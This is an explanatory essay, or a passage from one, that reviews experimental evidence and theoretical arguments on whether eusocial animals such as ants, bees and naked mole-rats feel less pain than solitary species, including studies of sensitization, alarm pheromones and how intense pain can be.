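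In 2017, Carolin Hübner and Tomer Czaczkes offered whole colonies of the same species a choice between steady and variable food, and the colonies showed no preference.

The colonies' indifference makes sense if each ant's luck is independent. Suppose 100 ants visit the variable source and each has an equal chance of finding 0.1 or 1.0 units. They would find about 55 units in total, usually between 46 and 64, compared with exactly 55 from the steady source. Because the ants' good and bad luck mostly cancels out, a colony should choose between sources by their average yield, and workers that served it perfectly would do the same.

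De Agrò and colleagues attribute single ants' strong avoidance of the variable food to how ants perceive sweetness. Many senses respond to ratios, so an increase from 0.1 to 0.2 feels as large as one from 0.5 to 1.0. On such a scale, the midpoint between 0.1 and 1.0 is their geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.1 \times 1.0}$, or about 0.32. An ant that judges food this way will rank the variable source well below a steady 0.55. Further experiments with different concentrations supported this explanation.

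The same habit could lead an ant to reject better food. If the variable source gave 0.1 or 1.1, it would average 0.6, but its geometric mean would be only 0.33. Recruitment may correct the mistake for the colony, since an ant that happens to find the richer solution can lay a stronger scent trail and draw others to it.

A worker can therefore be cautious for reasons unrelated to what the colony would lose if she died. The ants in these experiments were never in danger, and the worst outcome was weak syrup.

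## Nociception in social insects and mole-rats

If natural selection has dulled pain in expendable animals, an injured worker should become less sensitized than an injured solitary insect, or not sensitized at all. In the most direct test so far, Vorjans and colleagues injured the feet of black garden ant workers (*Lasius niger*) and measured whether the injured ants then reacted to milder heat than uninjured ones did.

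### Injured ants on a hot plate

The researchers first checked which temperatures healthy ants avoid. They put each ant in a dish with one side at room temperature, about 26 °C, and the other side heated. Ants spent about 55% of their time on the heated side when it was at 32 °C, but only about 39% when it was at 38 °C, because each visit was shorter. Ants therefore begin to avoid heat somewhere between those two temperatures.

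For the main experiment, the researchers anaesthetised 300 foragers in three groups of 100. They cut the foot off each ant's middle left leg in the first group, touched the same foot with a soldering iron at 150 °C for ten seconds in the second, and handled the foot without injuring it in the third. Twenty minutes, one day and four days after treatment, they put the ants on a hot plate and raised the temperature in steps from 25 to 42 °C. They measured from video how fast the ants walked and what share of the time they were moving.

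Ants walk at a fairly steady pace between 30 and 34 °C, so each group's average over that range served as its baseline. A group's threshold was the lowest temperature at which it walked significantly faster, or spent significantly more of its time moving, than at baseline.

| Time since injury | Measure | Uninjured | Foot cut off | Foot burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | Speed | 38 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |
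| 20 minutes | Time moving | 38 °C | 36 °C | 36 °C |
| 1 day | Speed | 38 °C | 38 °C | 40 °C |
| 1 day | Time moving | 38 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |
| 4 days | Speed | 38 °C | 36 °C | 40 °C |
| 4 days | Time moving | 40 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |

On the fourth day, ants that had lost a foot began to speed up at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38 °C. This is allodynia, because heat that had not made ants hurry before the injury now did. The loss of the foot's sense organs is unlikely to explain the change, because it should make an ant slower to react to heat.

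The figures for time spent moving are weaker support. Ants without a foot had a threshold of 38 °C on both the first and fourth days. They differed from the uninjured ants on the fourth day only because the latter's threshold had risen to 40 °C. Perhaps the uninjured ants had grown used to the hot plate and the injured ones had not. Injury would then have kept the ants from getting used to the heat, rather than lowered their threshold.

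The thresholds also call for statistical caution because they come from comparing each group with its own baseline, not with the other groups. Suppose injured ants sped up by 0.10 cm a second at 36 °C and uninjured ants by 0.07, each with a margin of error of 0.08. Only the injured ants would count as having responded, although the difference between the groups would be far too small to be reliable.

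The evidence for hyperalgesia, a stronger response to heat that is already harmful, is weaker. The researchers measured how steeply movement increased between 38 and 42 °C. One day after the injury, speed rose more steeply in ants missing a foot than in uninjured ants, but by the fourth day it did not. Time spent moving rose more steeply only at 20 minutes, when the ants had not fully recovered from the anaesthetic. The researchers also tested the ants in unmarked groups of five, so they could not follow individuals between days. When they reanalysed the data to allow for this, the allodynia result stayed essentially the same, but the hyperalgesia results changed slightly.

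The burned ants gave contradictory results. Compared with uninjured ants on the fourth day, they became more active at a lower temperature but sped up at a higher one. They may have been too badly hurt to run. In a preliminary trial, 43% of burned ants limped after 20 minutes, compared with 3% of uninjured ants. In the main experiment, 70 of the burned ants were alive after four days, compared with 85 of those that had lost a foot and 87 of the uninjured ones.

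Foragers are usually among the oldest workers in an ant colony, so the colony loses relatively little when they die. If expendability removed sensitization altogether, foragers should be the least likely to show it. The amputation results are evidence against this strongest form of the prediction. They do not show whether workers become less sensitized than other insects, because the researchers did not test queens or a solitary species on the same hot plate.

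### Bumblebees that accept heat for sugar

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether worker bumblebees' avoidance of harmful heat depends on what they gain by staying. A simple reflex would make them withdraw regardless. Each bee could feed from four feeders. Two were one colour and held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group.

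The bees first learned about the feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated two of the four feeders, both holding 40% sugar, to 55 °C. When the cool feeders also held 40% sugar, the share of meals that bees took from the heated pair fell from half to about 30%. Bees used the heated pair more often if the cool feeders held weaker syrup. With 10% sugar in the cool feeders, a bee that avoided the heat got only a quarter as much sugar in each sip.

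The choice seems to have depended on memory, because a bee cannot tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it. Early on, bees landed on an average of 2.45 feeders per trip without feeding, but by their last trip this had fallen to 1.09, apparently because they had learned which colours or places to go to. The brain must therefore have combined what the bee remembered about heat and sugar, which a reflex in the leg or mouthparts could not do.

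Hermit crabs, which are not eusocial, make a similar trade-off. They leave a shell to escape electric shocks, but it takes a higher voltage to drive them out of a kind of shell they prefer. Worker bumblebees are evidently flexible in a similar way. As Gibbons and colleagues acknowledge, the behaviour is consistent with pain but does not prove it.

A version of this experiment could test the argument about expendable units. If a worker has less to lose from a burn than a solitary bee, she should accept the same heat for a smaller gain in sugar. For example, a worker might feed at 55 °C to get 40% syrup instead of 30%, while a solitary bee might do so only if the alternative were 10%. For a fair comparison, the two bees would need to be equally hungry and equally easy to burn.

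### Grooming a heated antenna

An animal that licks or rubs a wound is responding to the location of the damage as well as to the injury itself. Some entomologists have argued that insects do not feel pain because they behave normally after an injury and do not tend it. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by touching one antenna of some bees with a 65 °C probe. They touched other bees with an unheated probe or left them untouched.

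In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot probe groomed the touched antenna for an average of 6.7 seconds and the other for 0.8 seconds. Bees touched with the unheated probe groomed the touched antenna for an average of 1.2 seconds and the other for 0.6 seconds, which was not a significant difference. The effect of heat was brief, and over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other, but no more after a hot touch than after an unheated one.

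Frogs with severed spinal cords can still move a leg roughly towards an irritated spot, so some protective movements do not need a brain. But nerves from a bee's antenna run straight into the brain, so the brain must take part when the bee grooms its antenna.

The experiment also included males, which can reproduce, whereas workers rarely do. Over the 25 minutes, workers groomed the touched antenna for an average of 23 seconds and males for 8 seconds. If expendable workers cared less about harm to their bodies, one would expect the opposite. However, the difference appeared whether or not the probe was hot, and the sexes did not clearly differ in the first two minutes. Males may just groom less, since male bumblebees also do not clean pollen off themselves.

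### Honeybees and morphine

Rats with arthritis will drink a solution containing a painkiller, while healthy rats prefer sugar water. Lame chickens also choose food containing a painkiller. For *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (2017), Groening, Venini and Srinivasan looked for the same behaviour in an insect. They kept honeybee foragers in cages of five, each with one feeder of sugar solution and another of sugar solution plus morphine.

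In one experiment, half of the bees wore a small metal clip that pinched a hind leg. These bees drank no more morphine than bees without clips. In the other experiment, half had lost a foot. Over four days, the injured bees drank an average of 0.25 g of the morphine solution each, compared with 0.20 g for uninjured bees. But they also drank more in total, 0.75 g against 0.65 g, so morphine made up about a third of what each group drank. Groening and colleagues suggest that the injured bees needed extra energy to fight infection and heal.

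The clips may not have pinched hard enough to keep hurting, but some bees tried to push them off. In 26 of the 49 cages of clipped bees, one or two bees lost their clips, sometimes along with part of the leg. Some of these clips may have come off because they were loose or caught on the edge of a dish.

These results seem to support the idea that injured workers feel little pain. But Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) object in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* that insects lack the opioid receptors through which morphine works in mammals. If morphine doesn't relieve a bee's pain, a bee in severe pain has no more reason to drink it than a bee in no pain.

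Morphine's effects on insects complicate the objection. Injections of it reduce the defensive reactions of praying mantises, crickets and honeybees to harmful stimuli, and naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids in mammals, cancels the effect. Groening and colleagues acknowledge that morphine may bind to another kind of receptor. However, reduced defensive reactions do not necessarily mean less pain, and the bees in the feeding experiment swallowed the drug rather than being injected with it.

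Crump and colleagues raise a second problem, which would remain even if morphine did relieve pain in bees. Both feeders were in the cage at the same time, so a bee might drink from both and feel better half an hour later without knowing which one had helped. Offering the two solutions on different days would make this easier to learn. Morphine also tastes bitter, which probably explains why even the uninjured bees preferred plain sugar solution. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against pain in honeybees, and it cannot show that their pain is weaker than a solitary insect's.

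Responses to morphine can mislead researchers studying mammals too. *Independent evolution of pain insensitivity in African mole-rats* (Smith, Park and Lewin, 2020) reports that naked mole-rats, which do respond to opioids, withdrew from a hot surface sooner after a morphine injection. When housed in groups, they also became aggressive and killed one another.

### Alarm scent and electric shocks

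A honeybee given an electric shock pushes out her sting. Researchers can measure her sensitivity by raising the voltage until she does so. *Ethanol-Induced Effects on Sting Extension Response and Punishment Learning* treats a higher threshold as a sign of analgesia, or reduced sensitivity to harmful stimuli. In the 1990s, Josué Núñez and colleagues reported that the main ingredient of the bees' alarm scent reduced this response, as morphine does.

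The same scent encourages free-flying bees to attack, so the weaker response to shock probably does not mean that the bees were less willing to sting. Responding less to shock could instead help a defender keep fighting after an injury. Mammals under stress respond similarly, releasing their own opioids and feeling less pain.

The finding that alarm scent makes bees respond less to shock is more certain than its explanation. *C-type allatostatins mimic stress-related effects of alarm pheromone on honey bee learning* notes that nobody has identified opioid-like peptides in insects, and proposes looking at allatostatins, a group of insect signalling molecules whose receptors resemble opioid receptors. If allatostatins turned out to carry the signal, "opioid" would be the wrong name for the mechanism, but the finding would still hold.

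A more serious uncertainty is whether the scent specifically reduces nociception. It also makes bees slower to learn to associate a smell with food, so it may affect their responses more broadly. Researchers could test this by checking whether it weakens bees' responses to harmless touches and flashes of light as much as their response to shock.

If the scent does reduce nociception, workers can ignore their wounds while defending the colony and still respond to injuries at other times. That would be useful, because a forager with a torn wing can usually still do some work if she takes care of herself. Selection for self-sacrifice would then favour a temporary reduction in nociception during an attack, and a worker's normal sensitivity could stay as high as a solitary insect's.

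### Comparison with fruit flies

Fruit flies are solitary, and researchers have studied their responses to injury more closely than those of any other insect. The flies that began to flee from 38 °C after losing a leg developed this sensitivity five to seven days after the injury and kept it for weeks. The ants showed allodynia by the fourth day, when the experiment ended, so we do not know whether theirs lasts as long. We also cannot compare the strength of the two responses, because the fly experiment measured escape attempts and the ant experiment measured walking.

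Fruit fly larvae become sensitized too. After ultraviolet light damaged their skin, more of them reacted quickly to a 45 °C probe by rolling like a corkscrew. This hyperalgesia lasted about a day.

Another experiment on larvae suggests how selection could change sensitization without changing ordinary nociception. The larvae make two forms of a heat-sensing protein called TRPA1. One works in the skin's nerves and triggers the immediate response to harmful heat. The other is active mainly in the brain and makes injured larvae respond to milder heat, which is a form of allodynia. When researchers disrupted the brain form, the allodynia disappeared but the larvae still reacted normally to harmful heat. Selection could therefore, in principle, remove a worker's lasting sensitivity after an injury and still leave it able to escape a flame. The *Lasius* experiment suggests that selection has not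 done this in that species.

Reviewers have also scored groups of insects on eight criteria for pain, including whether they have nociceptors, learn from harmful experiences, tend injuries and seek out painkillers. Crump and colleagues report that adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight, while adult bees, wasps and ants met four. The grooming experiment on bumblebees later added a fifth.

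A group can miss a criterion because nobody has tested it, so these scores do not show that flies feel more pain than ants. Crump and colleagues found no case of an adult insect convincingly failing a criterion. Flies and cockroaches include species that laboratories have studied for decades. The group that includes bees, wasps and ants also has many solitary species, so the scores do not separate eusocial insects from solitary ones. Vorjans and colleagues were the first to look for allodynia or hyperalgesia anywhere in that group, so there are still no results from a solitary bee or wasp to compare with those from their ants.

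### Naked mole-rats

Naked mole-rats are among the few eusocial mammals. They live underground in East Africa in colonies of up to 300, with one breeding queen. The popular claim that they feel no pain is a myth, according to *The naked truth*, a 2021 review.

The claim is based on experiments that found insensitivity to only some painful stimuli. *Selective Inflammatory Pain Insensitivity in the African Naked Mole-Rat (Heterocephalus glaber)* (Park, Lu and colleagues, 2008) compared naked mole-rats with mice. The two species were about equally quick to bite at a clip on the tail and to pull a foot away from heat. But when the researchers injected a foot with acid or capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, the mice licked that foot intensely and the naked mole-rats hardly responded.

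After an injection that inflamed their feet, naked mole-rats and mice both became more sensitive to pressure, but only the mice became more sensitive to heat. The mole-rats' feet swelled at least as much as the mice's. The mole-rats also licked and guarded a foot injected with formalin, though much less often than mice did, so an inability to lick does not explain their lack of response to acid and capsaicin.

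Capsaicin, acid and inflammation fail to produce the usual responses in naked mole-rats for different reasons. Capsaicin makes their nociceptors fire, and the signal reaches the spinal cord. But the nerves that carry it lack substance P, a chemical that strengthens pain signals in other mammals. They also connect to more cells deep in the spinal cord. In spinal cord slices, capsaicin-sensitive nerves activated 6 of 13 deep cells in naked mole-rats, compared with 2 of 30 in mice. Park and colleagues suggest that activity in these deep cells counteracts the usual pain signal. When they injected substance P around the spinal cord, naked mole-rats licked a foot that contained capsaicin.

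Adding substance P did not make naked mole-rats respond to acid, because acid does not make their nociceptors fire. In 2011, Ewan Smith and other researchers traced this to a sodium channel called NaV1.7. Nerves need sodium channels to produce an impulse, and acid blocks NaV1.7 even as it excites the nerve ending. In mice the excitation overcomes the block, but in naked mole-rats changes to a few of the channel's amino acids make the block stronger, so the impulse never starts.

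There is a third reason inflammation doesn't make naked mole-rats more sensitive to heat. Inflamed tissue releases nerve growth factor, which binds to a receptor called TrkA and makes nociceptors respond more strongly to heat. Omerbašić, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Hypofunctional TrkA Accounts for the Absence of Pain Sensitization*, found that the naked mole-rat's TrkA transmits this signal only weakly, apparently because of one to three amino acid changes. When they put the rat version of TrkA into naked mole-rat cells, nerve growth factor had its usual effect.

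Weak TrkA may also explain why adults have so few nociceptors in the skin. Three days after birth, the nerves to a naked mole-rat's skin contain about six thin, slow-conducting fibres, most of which detect damage, for every thicker one. By adulthood the ratio is about 1:1, whereas in mice it falls only from about 6:1 to 4:1. Naked mole-rats still have at least one route to sensitization, however. Qiu and Smith (2025), in *Artemin sensitises mouse (Mus musculus) and naked mole-rat (Heterocephalus glaber) sensory neurons*, found that artemin, another substance involved in inflammatory pain, sensitizes their nerve cells in a dish.

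This pattern does not fit the argument about expendable workers. If injuries to workers did little harm to the lineage, selection should have weakened the responses to bites, cuts and burns, the injuries most likely to kill or disable a worker, but those responses are intact. Naked mole-rats are also far from disposable, because they can live for more than 36 years and a worker can become a breeder. A worker's death may therefore deprive the colony of decades of work and the worker of a chance to have offspring.

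### Colony life or burrow conditions

The insensitivity might come from living in a colony, living underground or something else. Eigenbrod, Debus and colleagues compared nine species of burrowing rodent, some of them solitary, in *Rapid molecular evolution of pain insensitivity in multiple African rodents* (2019). They injected each species with capsaicin, acid and the pungent compound in mustard oil, and measured how long the animals licked or flicked the foot.

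| Species | Social life | Capsaicin | Acid | Mustard compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naked mole-rat | Eusocial | No response | No response | Responds |
| Damaraland mole-rat | Usually classed as eusocial | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| Natal mole-rat | Social | No response | Responds | Responds |
| Highveld mole-rat | Social | Responds | Responds | No response |
| Common mole-rat | Social | Responds | Responds | Responds |
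| Mahali mole-rat | Social | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| Cape mole-rat | Solitary | Responds | No response | Responds |
| East African root rat | Solitary | Responds | No response | Responds |
| Emin's mole-rat | Solitary | Responds | Responds | Responds |

Colony life does not predict the results. The Damaraland mole-rat also lives in colonies with few breeders, yet it responded to all three substances, while two of the three solitary species did not respond to acid. Living underground cannot fully explain the results either, since all nine species live underground and four of them responded to all three substances.

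The results for the Cape mole-rat and the root rat come from only four animals of each species given acid. The researchers classed a species as insensitive if its response to acid did not differ significantly from its response to a harmless injection. With four animals in each group, the difference would be significant only if every animal given acid licked for longer than every animal given the harmless injection. The Cape mole-rat has the same change in NaV1.7 as the naked mole-rat, which is good supporting evidence that it is insensitive. The root rat lacks this change, but like the other two acid-insensitive species, it has lower activity of genes for two acid-sensitive channels.

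Park and colleagues proposed that carbon dioxide was responsible for the naked mole-rat's insensitivity. Hundreds of animals breathing in a poorly ventilated burrow use up oxygen and produce carbon dioxide, which forms acid in the body's tissues. Acid in a tissue is a sign of damage in most mammals, but it usually wouldn't be in a naked mole-rat sleeping at the bottom of a pile of nestmates. Feeling pain every time it slept would not help the animal, however valuable it was to its colony.

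Later evidence gives this idea partial support. Many hibernating mammals, whose tissues may also become acidic, have a similar change in NaV1.7, while their close non-hibernating relatives lack it. But Smith and colleagues report that the carbon dioxide measured in naked mole-rat burrows was raised but below the level that generally alters breathing. Nobody had yet measured it in the sleeping chambers, where it should be highest. Crowding also cannot explain the Cape mole-rat and the root rat, which live alone.

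Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes of reduced pain in naked mole-rats. Nerve cells use a lot of energy, so having fewer of them could help the animals survive where food is scarce. The queen also keeps order by shoving other colony members, which might favour animals that tolerate rough treatment. If the shoving hypothesis is right, colony life contributed to reduced pain, but for a reason that has little to do with how replaceable a worker is.

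The highveld mole-rat gives the clearest example of a local cause. It often shares its burrows with Natal droptail ants, which bite intruders and inject venom into the wound. The researchers crushed the ants' abdomens in salt solution and injected the mixture into mole-rats' feet. Damaraland and Mahali mole-rats, which do not normally meet these ants, licked and lifted the foot. Highveld mole-rats did not react, and three of them did not react even to the undiluted mustard compound.

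Their nerve cells contain unusually large numbers of NALCN channels, which let sodium leak in. The leak makes it harder for a harmful chemical to trigger an impulse. When Eigenbrod and colleagues gave highveld mole-rats verapamil, a drug that blocks these channels, the animals responded to the venom and to the mustard compound. A day later, they were insensitive to the mustard compound again. Insensitivity probably lets the species live where stinging ants keep other mole-rats out. Although it evolved in a social animal, it would have benefited a solitary one living with the same ants in the same way.

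### Octopus arms and planarians

Octopuses can regrow lost arms, and the algae octopus, *Abdopus aculeatus*, sometimes sheds an arm after an injury. If its arms are expendable, it might benefit little from becoming sensitized when one is hurt.

These octopuses still become sensitized after injury. In 2014, Jean Alupay and colleagues crushed part of one arm and found that nerves in both the injured and uninjured arms remained more excitable than normal for at least 24 hours. Gibbons and colleagues note that octopuses also groom an arm that researchers have squeezed with forceps.

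The response in the uninjured arms suggests that sensitization protects the whole animal. An octopus that has just lost an arm may still be close to whatever attacked it, and it can grow a new arm only if it escapes. Damage to the replaceable arm, like a burn to a person's skin, is a sign of danger to the rest of the body.

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment, and some reproduce by tearing themselves in two. They avoid the mustard compound, as Smith and colleagues point out, even though an animal that regrows so readily might seem able to do without nociception. In 2017, Oscar Arenas and colleagues found that planarians also flee from harmful heat and that both responses require TRPA1, the same kind of protein that detects harmful heat in fruit flies. Putting the planarian protein into mutant flies that lacked their own restored the flies' avoidance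 of heat.

A planarian cut in half can regrow into two worms, but hot water kills the whole animal, including every fragment that could have regrown. It therefore makes sense that planarians flee from heat and irritant chemicals. A closer test of expendability would be to cut off a planarian's tail, which it can regrow, and see whether the rest of the worm becomes more sensitive to mild heat, as an ant does after losing a foot.

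## What willingness to die shows about pain

A honeybee that stings a bear may feel little pain when her abdomen tears, or she may feel a great deal and attack anyway. She also may not know that stinging will kill her, since she cannot have learned it from experience. We can therefore infer little about how much pain she feels from her death alone.

### Four explanations of a fatal defence

| Explanation | What happens | What researchers would expect to see |
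|---|---|---|
| Weaker pain | Injuries always hurt workers less than they hurt similar solitary insects | Weaker sensitization, even when no enemy is near |
| Stronger opposing drive | Injuries hurt as usual, but the urge to defend the nest outweighs the pain | Normal sensitization at rest, and normal learning from injuries during a fight |
| Temporary suppression | The nervous system dulls pain during an attack | Normal sensitization at rest, but poorer learning from injuries during a fight |
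| No feeling needed | The nervous system produces the attack without any experience | The attack continues without the brain, or takes no account of what is at stake |

Testing workers away from any fight would show whether they generally feel less pain, or whether fighting temporarily suppresses their pain or triggers a drive that overrides it. The garden ants that lost a foot became sensitized, though perhaps less than a solitary insect would.

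An opposing drive and suppression are harder to tell apart, because a worker would keep fighting in either case. Researchers could pair a smell with an electric shock while bees are exposed to alarm scent, then test a day later whether the bees remember the smell. They should remember it better if they felt the full shock but had a stronger urge to attack than if the scent dulled the shock. Alarm scent slows learning about food, so the researchers would have to rule out a general effect on memory.

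The last explanation is the hardest to exclude. If an attack continues after researchers disconnect the brain, it probably needs no feeling, but even one that needs the brain may not involve feeling. Flexible behaviour makes feeling more plausible without proving it. For example, *Glossotermes* soldiers burst in tunnels and flee when outside them, but they might be following a simple rule triggered by the touch of the tunnel walls.

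### Guards and alarm scent

Honeybee guards seem less sensitive to shocks than foragers. Roussel, Carcaud and colleagues (2009), in *Reappraising Social Insect Behavior through Aversive Responsiveness and Learning*, gave 151 guards and 205 nectar foragers increasingly strong shocks. The guards pushed out their stings less often, especially at low voltages. The next day, they were also worse at learning which of two smells came with a shock.

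This fits the idea that defenders feel less pain, but pushing out the sting is a defensive act. Guards may feel the shock just as strongly but need more provocation before they sting. Roussel and colleagues also used the sting response to measure learning, so a guard could have remembered the smell without pushing out its sting. Both groups are workers, so the difference cannot be due to sterility.

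The evidence for temporary suppression is contradictory. In *Alarm pheromone induces stress analgesia via an opioid system in the honeybee*, Núñez, Almeida and colleagues (1997) found that the main ingredient of alarm scent dulls a bee's response to shock and that naloxone, the opioid blocker, counteracts the effect.

*Pheromones modulate responsiveness to a noxious* (2018) found the opposite with the same substance. Each bee received two series of shocks, and some bees were exposed to the substance in between. When the series were 15 minutes apart, unexposed bees responded less the second time, probably from fatigue, but exposed bees responded as much as the first time. When the series were a day apart, exposed bees responded more the second time.

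Even then, the exposed bees ended up responding about as often as the unexposed ones, so the increase may partly reflect a lower starting point. The 1997 experiment used a different subspecies, which might explain why the results differ. It is still unclear whether alarm scent weakens or strengthens a bee's response to shock.

### The value of a worker's future labour

Tomasik expects sterile workers to feel significant pain, though he thinks there may be "a kernel of truth" in the claim that they feel little. On the website Reducing Suffering, he argues that a worker bee's death deprives her colony of everything she would have contributed later, so she should avoid injuries and learn from those she survives. Pain would help her do both. He compares her to a soldier, whose country may sacrifice him but still needs him to try hard not to get hurt.

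Tomasik also points out that parents who risk their lives for their children presumably still suffer enormously when they are hurt. A political dissident may knowingly risk prison, but being starved and beaten there still feels awful. These examples show that people who are willing to sacrifice themselves can still feel intense pain, as the opposing-drive explanation requires.

Human parents and soldiers who are willing to die are weaker evidence about pain in ants. Human pain evolved in people who could usually have children, so injuries could greatly reduce their reproduction. Natural selection might have weakened pain in a sterile ant caste without weakening it in these people.

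The argument from future labour also depends on how much labour remains. Suppose a worker contributes one unit a day and has 20 days left. If a wound cuts her output by a tenth, the colony loses 2 units. If she has only half a day left, the colony loses 0.05 units, so pain that makes her protect the wound benefits the colony very little.

Some defenders are close to this point. A honeybee without her sting will soon die, and an old *Neocapritermes* termite has jaws too worn to collect much food. Tomasik's argument gives little reason to expect strong pain in either.

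Animals near the end of life could still feel strong pain. Their pain would fade only if selection had produced a nervous system that reduces pain with age. Tomasik suggests that evolution may have given each species one fixed strength of pain. He also thinks that an animal with little time left would lose little by keeping its ability to learn from injury. The sensitized garden ants were probably old, which fits his suggestion. Comparing sensitization in young and old *Neocapritermes* workers would test it better.

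*Copidosoma* soldiers are better candidates for weak pain, because the whole caste dies without reproducing. Selection could reduce their pain throughout life without affecting the siblings that become adult wasps. But an injured soldier may be less able to protect those siblings while they are still feeding, so even this caste could benefit from avoiding injury.

### The scaling problem

Suppose a cautious insect gives a serious injury a weight of 100 and a meal a weight of 5. It should accept the meal if the risk of injury is below 5%. A bolder insect accepts any risk up to 10%. It may give the injury a weight of 50 and the meal 5, or it may give the injury 100 and the meal 10:

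$$\frac{5}{50} = \frac{10}{100} = 10\%$$

Both sets of weights always lead to the same choice. If the weights represent feelings, the bold insect may feel half as much pain from an injury as the cautious one, or the same pain from an injury and twice as much pleasure from a meal, and its choices cannot show which. Tomasik concludes that anyone comparing the two insects has to choose an exchange rate between their feelings, because evolutionary reasoning does not supply one.

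The second set of weights is the first set doubled. A reader commenting on *Might intense agony be widespread*, an essay about pain in simple animals, made the general point that multiplying every reward and punishment by the same positive number leaves an animal's choices unchanged. That number could be close to zero or very large, so an animal might feel almost nothing, or far more than we suppose, and still behave in the same way.

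Measuring responses to harm and reward separately helps only a little. In tests of 198 honeybees, Roussel and colleagues found that a bee's response to shocks did not predict its response to sugar. The two sensitivities can evidently vary independently, so boldness could come from a change in either. But a bee's sensitivity to shocks is not necessarily proportional to the pain it feels.

One proposed unit of feeling is the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that an individual can notice. Knutsson objects that nobody knows what this would be for a fish. He adds that the suffering of a being with a great many such differences might not seem especially severe.

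In arguing for weaker pain, Shulman assumes that a simple animal can function with less intense emotions because it has fewer gradations of feeling. Those who hold the opposite view assume that having fewer gradations makes it easier for the animal to reach its worst possible state.

We cannot tell how intense an insect's pain can get from how many levels of pain it has. An insect with three levels might have levels of 1, 2 and 3, and so could never suffer much. Another might have levels of 1, 50 and 100, and might reach 100 after any serious injury.

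Brain anatomy might provide evidence about pain that an animal's choices cannot. Tomasik speculates that an animal twice as reckless as another might have pain regions half as large relative to its pleasure regions. However, *Might intense agony be widespread* cites research in which more intense experiences were sometimes associated with thinner or less active brain regions.

### Pain while dying

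Because an animal cannot learn from its own death, natural selection does not directly limit how bad dying feels. Suppose two ants are trapped under a stone with no chance of escaping or helping their colonies, and one feels a hundred times as much pain as the other. The difference does not affect how many of their relatives survive, so selection cannot favour either ant.

Selection indirectly limits how painful dying can be, because an ant probably uses the same nerves when she is dying as when an enemy bites her leg. If severe pain kept her from working after bites she could survive, selection would tend to reduce it, and dying would hurt less too. Tomasik accepts that other pains constrain the pain of death to some extent, but thinks dying could still be very painful, even for reckless animals.

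A defender that dies slowly may still help her colony. A honeybee can chase and bite an attacker after losing her sting, but not if pain disables her. Selection could therefore favour duller pain, or a drive strong enough to overcome it. Once she can no longer act, her pain makes no difference to the colony.

Insects may also take longer to die than large animals. Tomasik notes that a mammal's brain can lose its oxygen within seconds when circulation fails, whereas most insects take in air through tiny openings in their bodies. If insects feel pain, they could suffer for a long time after a fatal injury.

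### Less pain per injury, but more injuries

An animal that feels less pain from each injury can suffer more in total if it is injured more often. For example, ten injuries at 10 units of pain each add up to 100, while thirty at 5 units each add up to 150. Tomasik makes the same point about stunt performers, who may be less bothered by pain than office workers but may feel more of it over their lives.

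He adapts a graph from economics to show how boldness could affect the total. In a simple version, every unit of food is worth $b$ to an animal, and the pain it risks for the next unit rises with the amount $q$ that it has already gathered, as $cq$. The animal stops when $cq = b$. Adding up the pain to that point gives

$$\text{total pain} = \frac{1}{2}cq^2 = \frac{b^2}{2c}$$

If $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 1, the animal gathers 10 units and its total pain is 50. If $c$ falls to 0.5, getting any given unit is half as painful, but the animal gathers 20 units and its total pain rises to 100. If it needs only 10 units and stops there, its total pain falls to 25.

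Tomasik guesses that less pain per injury would usually outweigh the extra injuries, but he is unsure how to compare the units between species. If an animal is instead bold because its rewards feel better, each injury still hurts as much, so more injuries mean more pain.

Workers may be injured more often than solitary insects, even if they are no bolder, because some of them do dangerous jobs for the colony. When a colony replaces workers quickly, more individuals live and die, so the total suffering could be high even if each worker feels little.

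### Whether simple animals could feel extreme pain

*Might intense agony be widespread* presents intense pain in insects, crustaceans and fish as a serious possibility that deserves more research. One argument is that mild discomfort might not be enough to make an animal protect itself. Richard Dawkins suggested in 2011 that a less intelligent animal might need more pain to learn a lesson, and Nautilus' *Even Worms Feel Pain* (2022) reports a similar argument from an evolutionary biologist. Pain might also fill a larger share of a simple animal's mind. If an animal with only 10,000 neurons used all of them to process pain, it might suffer more than one that used 10,000 of its 10 million.

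The essay cites an experiment on flies that researchers genetically modified to detect capsaicin. When their food contained capsaicin, the flies ran away, pulled at their mouthparts and eventually starved. Painkillers reduced or eliminated these reactions. The flies' avoidance of capsaicin was stronger than their drive to eat, but because of the scaling problem, this does not show how intense either feeling was, if they felt anything.

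The essay also cites an estimate that shrimp suffer 8% as intensely as humans. A reader replied that the book behind this figure used three models, which gave 40%, 6.6% and 0.035% after allowing for the chance that shrimp feel nothing. The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

Wladimir Alonso, who studies animal welfare, objected to the essay's evolutionary argument. He argued that a simple animal could react dramatically by reflex, or because mild pain is enough to trigger its escape. He added that intense pain probably places extra demands on the body, so selection should favour a less demanding mechanism if it works equally well.

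Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim developed this position in a series of posts that began in 2025. They distinguish the range of pain, or how intense it can become, from its resolution, or how finely an animal can distinguish intensities. Their third post, *The (Ψ) Interspecific Affect GPT* (2026), introduces a chatbot that guides users through the evidence on how intense a species' pain could be. The chatbot defaults to a narrow range unless there is positive evidence for a wider one. It also includes the speculative possibility that an animal with little control over its feelings might experience intense, poorly regulated pain. Alonso and Schuck-Paim add that people may still have good reason to act cautiously in case a species feels more than the evidence suggests.

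The default is reasonable if intense pain takes more resources to produce than mild pain. If it doesn't, selection gives no reason to expect one over the other, provided both lead to the same behaviour. The series proposed measuring the energy that nervous systems use, but Alonso later accepted that no known rule converts energy use into intensity of pain. Greater energy use could also reflect finer distinctions between sensations, general arousal or preparation to move.

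Alonso agreed that the method may work best for comparing closely related animals with similar nervous systems. Biologists could therefore compare a sterile worker with a queen of the same species, or with a closely related solitary bee. If the worker's nervous system used less energy after the same injury, that would be consistent with weaker pain, but it could also mean she was less aroused or less prepared to flee.

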